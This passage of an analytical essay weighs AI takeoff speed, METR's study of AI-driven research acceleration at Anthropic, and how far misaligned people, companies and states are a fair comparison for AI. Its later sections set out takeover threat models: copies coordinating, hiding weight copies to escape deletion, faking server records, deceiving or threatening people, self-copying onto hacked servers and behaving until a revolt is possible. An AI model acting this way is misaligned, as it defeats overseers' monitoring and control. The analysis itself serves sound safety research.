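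Thorstad's stronger objection is that computers have become exponentially more powerful, but performance at many tasks has risen only roughly linearly. In chess, for example, each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points, however many doublings came before. An explosion in software efficiency might therefore produce only steady gains in ability.

Steady gains could still be quick. If each doubling of efficiency helped as much as a doubling of hardware, and efficiency doubled every four months, a chess program would gain 90 to 180 rating points a year. The best programs gained about 43 a year as they crossed the human range. Thorstad mainly argues against an intelligence explosion that takes machines far beyond human level. Claim B requires much less improvement, because a few standard deviations would be enough to move an AI away from human level. His argument about the burden of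 proof is persuasive against a prediction of fifty doublings, but much less so against a prediction of ten.

### When researchers have to wait for computers

If a company had a million brilliant researchers but no more chips than before, most of them would be waiting their turn to test an idea. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and finding mistakes in the code before running it. How fast research could go depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

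Economists describe this with a production function. Let *E* be research effort, *L* the amount of labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, all equal to 1 at the start. If labour and experiments have equal weight,

*E* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*). A low *σ* means that thinking is a poor replacement for experiments. With *K* fixed at 1, more labour has these effects:

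| *σ* | Effort with 12 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Maximum, however much labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 5.0 | 30 | none |

When *σ* is below 1, adding researchers can speed up research only to a certain limit. At 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the pace. The limit also depends on the weights. If experiments had a weight of only one fifth, the same *σ* would allow a fivefold increase.

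Compute can slow the loop even where there is no ceiling. At *σ* = 1, doubling the labour multiplies effort by about 1.4 instead of 2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 26% longer than the last. Ten doublings would take almost twelve years, compared with 25 months in the earlier table. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2. An estimate of *r* is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of *σ*.

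The best-known attempt to measure *σ* produced two incompatible estimates. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a *σ* of about 2.6, which means researchers could easily substitute thinking for compute. Their other model assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the best current models, and its estimate was close to zero. Compute would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion if the first estimate is right, but would prevent one if the second is. Ten years of data from four companies aren't enough to show whether the second model's assumption is correct.

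### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides more direct evidence. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic progress, and staff surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

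The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

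The interval leaves out some uncertainty. Brinsa points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, or its scores may have understated it, and either would make the later acceleration look larger.

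The unreleased models matter a good deal to the result. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Three newer internal models make that harder to believe. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

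#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

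METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". The study therefore shows at most the early stage of the feedback loop, in which people use AI to work faster, and not what happens once people are no longer needed.

METR also looked for algorithm, data and compute bottlenecks to progress in the next twelve months, and saw no significant ones. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of particular bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

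#### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

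Anthropic has a sensible reason to hide the details if they would speed up its rivals, but hiding them leaves the public relying on the judgement of a single group, METR, which depends on Anthropic for access. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Still, METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic had not volunteered. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was only just below two, at 1.97 by METR's calculation from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

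#### What a doubled pace implies about compute

For overall progress to double in speed, software progress must more than double, because bigger training runs supply part of the total. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms contribute about 44% of total growth, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply. If total progress became 1.9 times as fast and compute growth did not speed up, software progress must have become about three times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. These estimates assume that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

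If *σ* were 0.5 and labour and experiments had equal weight, the ceiling would be 2, so a 2.6-fold increase would be impossible. Davidson also concludes that the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he had heard from economists. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, and that this was always the most plausible version of the objection. At *σ* = 0.67, for example, AI could already have produced the 2.6-fold increase, but the ceiling would be only 4.

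Discussing the study, Davidson says he has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research completely, because it is better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". The distinction matters for claim B because complete automation would give a company a very large research staff, but how far that staff could get on the same computers would still depend on *r* and *σ*.

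### Measures of automation

Most companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does rather than on how quickly their models improve. Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Patel reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures may contain errors that outsiders cannot see.

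Extending the index gives quite different dates depending on the curve used. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. But technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow by a constant factor in each period. Going from 1% to 26% in six months multiplied the odds by about 35, and at that rate Claude would lead 90% of the work by about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead most of the research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year.

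The last few per cent of the work to be automated may matter most. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A company could therefore see modest benefits for years and then a sudden increase, or it could get stuck because AI could not do the remaining tasks. Real projects are less tidy, since AI also helps with the tasks that people lead.

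Employees' impressions of their productivity are a poor guide to the company's progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If that estimate were right, the production function above would explain a 2.6-fold increase in software progress with a *σ* between 0.67 and 0.8. If they were only three times as productive, even perfect substitution would give no more than a twofold increase. The same measurement of progress can therefore support very different views about bottlenecks, depending on whether one believes the polls.

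People in other jobs make smaller claims. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Counting code avoids some of that bias. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about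 $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, though greater use is only weak evidence that they discovered more.

Some public evidence looks much less dramatic. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Both wrote before METR's study, which used data they could not see. Naam's point still matters because the study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and much research begins with deciding what the task should be.

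### Forecasts of the gap

Forecasters usually give dates for human-level AI, but how long AI stays near human level matters more for the comparison with misaligned people. An AI that reached human level in 2050 and was far beyond it by 2051 would leave less time to learn from it than one that reached human level next year and stayed near it for a decade.

The shortest estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

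- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Every member of the team expects the first milestone to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They wrote this in November 2026, so they consider it quite possible that both milestones will arrive within fourteen months of that date, with an even shorter gap between the two.

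The group's methods give different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives about July or September 2027, while extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times its original pace in November 2026. That figure is their reading of METR's result, and they calculate it by adding 80% of an acceleration of 0.9 to the original pace of 1.

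These forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of the model. Lifland and colleagues take this as a sign that they were too cautious. It also shows that the model left out something important, which they have not yet been able to identify.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reaches an even shorter estimate by a simpler method. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she notes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive because a feedback loop that has doubled the pace once may not do so again. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, according to Lifland and colleagues, but only if software can keep accelerating without more chips,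 which is the point in dispute.

Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. On most versions of this forecast, AI reaches the second milestone between a few months and three years after the first. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

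Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, long argued that the transition would be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he expected the world economy to complete a doubling in four years before it first doubled in one. That would give societies several years of visible, unusually rapid change before the fastest period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned of "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The warning does not mention superintelligence, and it doesn't necessarily contradict his older forecast, since a gradual transition can include dangerous years. Mother Jones describes such near-term predictions as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

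The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition was demanding: an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, and the institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel forecast when AGI would arrive, which doesn't directly show how long AI would stay near that level afterwards.

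Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion remain unconvinced. One complained that METR's report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Genewein and colleagues also take seriously Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", with effects about as large as the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. But AI could spread slowly through the economy while advancing rapidly in laboratories. For example, hospitals and courts could take twenty years to adopt a system that developers surpassed within a year.

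All these forecasts assume some order in which AI gains abilities. Because computers can score so much of AI research, AI may well automate it before it can drive in a snowstorm or negotiate a divorce. Progress could then already be accelerating before any system reached human level in every field. If better software also improved the slowest skills, they would cross the human range faster than the leading ones had, and AI would be near human level at everything only briefly. If those skills depended on robots, years of experience or slow results from the real world, faster research would help them much less, and AI could be far better than people at research long before it reached human level in every field.

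## What the comparison with people and companies still supports

However long AI stays near human level, comparing it with misaligned people is useful only if what restrains people would also restrain AI. Dishonest people have limited time and reach. They usually need others to cooperate, and some of those others refuse or report them. They face punishment if caught. They eventually die, as companies eventually go bankrupt, and even the most powerful have rivals of similar strength.

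### What restrains dishonest people and companies

Investigators' records of workplace fraud show how well some of these checks work. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $104,000, but some very large cases raised the average to $1,457,000. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed just under a quarter of the frauds. Employers dismissed 68% of the culprits, and 54% of the cases went to law enforcement.

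No single group exposes most corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 19% of cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35% of cases before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened American accounting rules, and slightly more than half afterwards.

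These checks are slow, and they miss an unknown number of frauds. Societies can live with that partly because one dishonest accountant, working about 2,000 hours a year, can do only limited damage before somebody notices. A hundred copies of an AI running around the clock would do 438 years of full-time work in twelve months. If auditors look at the books once a year, that gives dishonest copies an enormous advantage. If a program flags every suspicious payment, the copies will set it off far more often than one accountant would, and people may catch them sooner.

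A misaligned AI may need cooperation even more than a human criminal does. Most adults can open a bank account or rent an office without special permission, but an AI might not be able to. Grace thinks AI systems may well receive no wages, since they would do the work they were trained for without pay and their owners would keep the proceeds. Employers who can't verify an AI's aims also have a reason to prefer people, or simpler AI tools, for work that requires trust. But the owners can lift these restrictions whenever they like, and an agent is worth more to them if it can pay suppliers and sign contracts.

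Copies with the same misaligned aims would have little reason to report each other. But developers can record every command an AI issues and put it in the same tempting situation a thousand times, which no employer can do with an accountant. Rewards might also help, since Dyck and colleagues found that paying people to expose frauds against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. A developer could train a different model as a monitor and reward it for reporting misconduct.

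Punishment works on people partly because they have one life and prison uses up some of it. If an AI instance's owners pause it for a year, it resumes as though no time had passed. The threat of deletion might deter an AI with lasting aims, but it would also give the AI a reason to hide copies of itself. Deleting every known copy works only if the weights have not leaked, and a fast connection can transfer them in minutes. Courts can still fine or imprison the people who run the AI.

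How much of each check remains depends on what the AI can do. The table assumes a misaligned AI with lasting aims of its own.

| Check | Human skill, many copies | Copies and self-modification | Well above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time and reach | Weak: compute sets the limit, not working hours | Weaker: it could make each copy cheaper to run | Weak for mental work, but experiments and construction still take time |
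| Need for others' cooperation | Strong for money, premises and physical work | Strong while it runs on other people's computers | Uncertain: it may persuade or pay the people it needs, or use robots |
| Insiders who refuse or report | Weak among copies, though monitoring can partly replace it | Weaker if it can edit the records or retrain reluctant copies | Weak: people may not understand what they see |
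| Punishment | Weak for the AI, strong for its owners | The same | Weak for the AI, and its owners may no longer control it |
| Death or bankruptcy | Strong only if no copy of the weights has leaked | Weaker: altered versions are harder to recognise | Weak once it can keep itself running |
| Rivals of similar strength | Strong if other AI systems are as capable and don't join it | Depends on whether rivals improve as fast | Only other AI systems could be rivals |

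Even the first column is a poor match for a human criminal, since only the need for cooperation is clearly as strong as it is for people. The last two rows depend on outside facts, such as how well a company guards a file and who else has a good model.

### Grace's argument about corporations

The objection to the comparison is harder to sustain for companies, because they too are more capable than any person. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents and that people already share the world with them. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and that it was more important to make corporations behave as responsible members of society.

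Grace turned the same observation into an objection to the usual case for AI catastrophe. She took that case and replaced "AI system" with "corporation" throughout:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Its goals will probably be very bad for people if it pursues them without limit. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a precise goal, and one that cared only about revenue would eventually harm society to get it.
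3. Corporations are far more capable than any individual, so they will destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control of the future.

Most people accept that corporations cause real problems but do not expect them to end civilisation. Grace concludes that the original argument proves too much. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. In that case, she says, the argument about AI should refer to these differences, and its defenders should show that the differences matter.

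*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, lists many such differences. The most obvious is that a company's decisions pass through people with their own interests. Even tobacco companies, which the article says have sometimes acted psychopathically, employ people who would object to a plan that killed everybody. An executive who had a rival's chief executive murdered would personally risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit.

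The fraud figures partly support this reply, since employees do expose wrongdoing, but the wrongdoing can continue for a year first. Tobacco companies employed thousands of ordinary people and still sold a deadly product. Human insiders seem better at preventing a disaster that would also harm them than at preventing gradual harm to strangers. Companies may also lose some of this protection as they replace employees with AI, which would make their past record a less reliable guide to their future behaviour.

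Another reply is that companies coordinate poorly. Arbital imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It would probably not play much better than its best player. It would do far better at a task that can be divided among many people, as Boeing does when it designs an aircraft that no single engineer could match. Business strategy is more like Go, and companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

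Current AI teams also have trouble coordinating. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. So poor coordination does not yet clearly distinguish companies from AI. But developers can also improve the single agent or run it faster, whereas a company can't make its chief executive think at ten times the speed.

The reply about copying is stronger. A company can copy its best engineer's manuals but not the engineer, whereas an AI's owner needs only more chips to run more copies of it. This difference would exist as soon as AI reached human level, before any self-improvement.

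Arbital adds that companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on, for example, whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts at reform tend to produce bureaucracy. Even a company determined to improve would have to work with human brains, while an AI could change its own algorithms.

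Grace's argument shows that something can be goal-directed and more capable than any person without being catastrophic. She doesn't claim that AI will be as manageable as companies, and her argument doesn't show it, because most of the reasons she suggests for companies' good record might not apply to an AI workforce. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

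### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Copying is also the basis of Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside the question of why AI systems would attack and asks whether they could win. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that it takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The training compute could therefore run it for

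10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each, over 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and their research could make each computer run more of them. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to destroy civilisation using only the internet.

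His total is 40 times the estimate for the earlier example's model, because he assumes 2,000 times as much training compute and 50 times as much compute to run each copy. If memory limits cut the number a hundredfold, as they might for long tasks, 3 million copies would remain. That is as many workers as a very large city has, and the number would have to grow many times over to be comparable to a planet's population.

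Karnofsky also explicitly assumes that the copies work together against people. Critics can reasonably object that this assumption is most of the problem. If several companies and governments had AI systems, some of those systems might help people stop the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because their total number and resources then matter more than who nominally owns the systems.

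Coordinating in secret is hard, though. An army could overthrow most governments if every soldier agreed, but no soldier can safely find out who else would join, and this helps protect governments. Copies of one model might not have this difficulty, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Models from different companies would know much less about one another and may have different aims.

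A second objection is that AI systems depend on equipment that people can switch off. Karnofsky thinks they would need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them. Or they might fake the records on a company's own servers to look as if they were doing their jobs. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

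A secret headquarters would be expensive at first. A chip like the one in the earlier examples could run four of Karnofsky's copies, ignoring memory, so a million copies would need 250,000 chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $4.4 billion a year, which is difficult to hide. If the cost of running the same AI fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the annual bill would be under $70 million three years later. The physical check is strong when human-level AI first arrives, but it weakens even if the AI never improves. The copies could avoid the expense by faking records on servers that a company already pays for, but one suspicious engineer could expose them.

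Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but not enough to persuade the world to stop using AI systems. He argues that people in revolutions start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success, and that AI systems would mostly behave until then, with only scattered incidents. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fits his prediction about how the world would respond to such incidents, since OpenAI paused some training and then continued. But the attack did lead to tighter controls, and it is not evidence that the agents were waiting for a chance to revolt.

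Keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger either. If developers ran human-level AI on only a few machines, one AI that broke into enough other servers could start copying itself onto them. Carl Shulman, quoted by Karnofsky, describes all the other large computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Whether a single AI with only human-level skill could break into enough servers depends heavily on how secure they are.

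### Teams, companies and states

A small group may be a better comparison than one person for an AI with many copies. Like the AI, a team has a range of skills and can divide up work, and police have long experience with criminal gangs. But gang members quarrel, leave and confess, and a gang can't grow from ten members to a thousand by renting computers. The comparison works best for a few AI instances that can't get more compute.

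The comparison with companies captures how an AI could be very capable and have aims that nobody fully controls. It also suggests practical measures, such as audits, licences and liability. But Arbital points out that a company has no basic speed advantage over its employees, because adding people does not make any of them think faster. A regulator who takes six months to answer can keep up with a company whose managers also take months to decide. An AI running ten times as fast as a person could do five years' worth of desk work in those six months.

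*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most powerful human organisations are the ones to examine. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals, apparently come close to using them many times, and brought disaster to a great many people. Companies' better record may even depend on governments, which would never let a company keep nuclear weapons. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The post concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

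That record is also short. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. So the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't rule out a risk that few people would accept from a new technology.

A state is the closest match for Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. Both have large populations, and no higher authority can simply arrest them, so people would have to rely on deterrence, treaties and alliances. But the copies would start in someone else's data centre, without a state's territory, food or army. A state also depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. A reader of the forum post remarked that states are at least supposed to serve their citizens, and a population of misaligned copies would have no such duty to people.

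The right comparison for an AI can change even if its skills stay the same. One instance on a guarded server is roughly like an untrustworthy employee. Thousands of instances in one business are more like a company, and millions with their own income and computers would be more like a state. Falling costs could take an AI through all three stages within several years, making rules written for an employee obsolete well before anyone built a more intelligent model.

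### When people have AI too

People facing a misaligned AI would have tools of their own. Grace argues that human-level capability changes over time, because the relevant human has the best available tools. An AI agent that made art would be much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022 who had an AI image generator. On this view, the gap that matters is between an AI agent and people using AI, and it could stay small while both improved enormously.

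Grace lists some advantages an agent would keep over a person with tools. There may be no tool equivalent to the agent's ability, and an agent can take the final goal into account at every step. It can also use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool, though she thinks this matters mainly for brief tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to get a calculator.

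But large tasks become brief as AI gets faster. Suppose an agent does a job in an hour, and a person with the same AI needs another 15 minutes to give instructions and check the result. The agent alone is only 1.25 times as fast as the person with AI. If better AI cuts the hour to one minute and the person still needs the extra 15, the agent is 16 times as fast. The person could skip the checking, but would then have no protection if the AI was misaligned. Human-machine chess teams lost their advantage in a similar way, first in fast games and later in slow ones.

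The gap also depends on whose side the AI systems are on. Let *H* be the amount of mental work that people do, *N* the amount that all AI systems do, and *f* the share of the AI work that goes into a joint effort against people. If the rest helps people, the strength of the misaligned side relative to everyone else is

*fN* ÷ (*H* + (1 − *f*)*N*).

Suppose AI does as much work as people. If a tenth of the AI work is hostile, the ratio of hostile work to work on the human side is about 5%, and if nine tenths is hostile, it is 82%. If the amount of AI work then grows tenfold, the first ratio rises to 10% and the second to 450%. More AI is therefore extremely dangerous if most of it is hostile, but not especially dangerous as long as most of it remains on the human side.

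This arithmetic favours people because it assumes that all the loyal systems stop their normal jobs to help and that defence is no harder than attack. Most importantly, *f* may change suddenly. If most of the world's AI work comes from copies of two or three models, a hidden flaw in one of them could affect a third or more of that work at once. Using several independently developed models would reduce this risk, unless their developers all made the same mistake.

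How much power an AI gains from surpassing people depends on the activity. Grace guesses that AI has a lot of room to surpass people in the areas that matter, though she doesn't consider this obvious. If there were little room, she suggests, brilliant AI prosecutors might face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, and nothing would change. Some tasks have little room for improvement. Forks are already about as good as they can be, and weather may be too chaotic to predict much further ahead. In areas like these, even an AI well above human level might gain little power from its lead. Cyberattacks and weapons are more worrying, because an attacker may need to succeed only once before the defenders catch up.

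### Motives and power

A comparison with people may hold for longer for an AI's motives than for its abilities. Grace observes that she has many goals, including good romance, and that trying to take over the universe would be a ridiculous way to achieve almost any of them. An AI trying to maximise Amazon's market share might get people to buy far too much without ever finding that murder was its best strategy. Some goals also have too short a time limit to justify a long campaign for power. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed game should not spend the time accumulating resources.

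An AI might also have fairly human aims. Grace points out that image generators trained on photographs produce faces that nearly always have noses, and she thinks an AI trained on examples of human values might learn those values just as well. She accepts that training might instead produce a system that only pretends to have them, and then its real aims could be almost anything. Even ruthless company directors want to stay alive and have families and reputations to protect, but a misaligned AI may have no equivalent concerns.

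Greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI's aims less human, but more power can change what an agent does with the same aims. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 30% of what it wants by working within the law, all of it by seizing power, and none of it if it tries to seize power and fails. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. For nearly every person, that chance is close to zero, so societies rarely discover who would try if they had a real chance of succeeding.

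A single instance of an AI might have a 0.1% chance of taking power, while a large population of copies with the same aims might have a 40% chance. In that case, the single instance would obey the law but the population would not. Developers could therefore learn little about what the population would do from years of good behaviour by the single instance. To learn more, they would have to test the AI in situations where it appeared to have a real chance of taking power.
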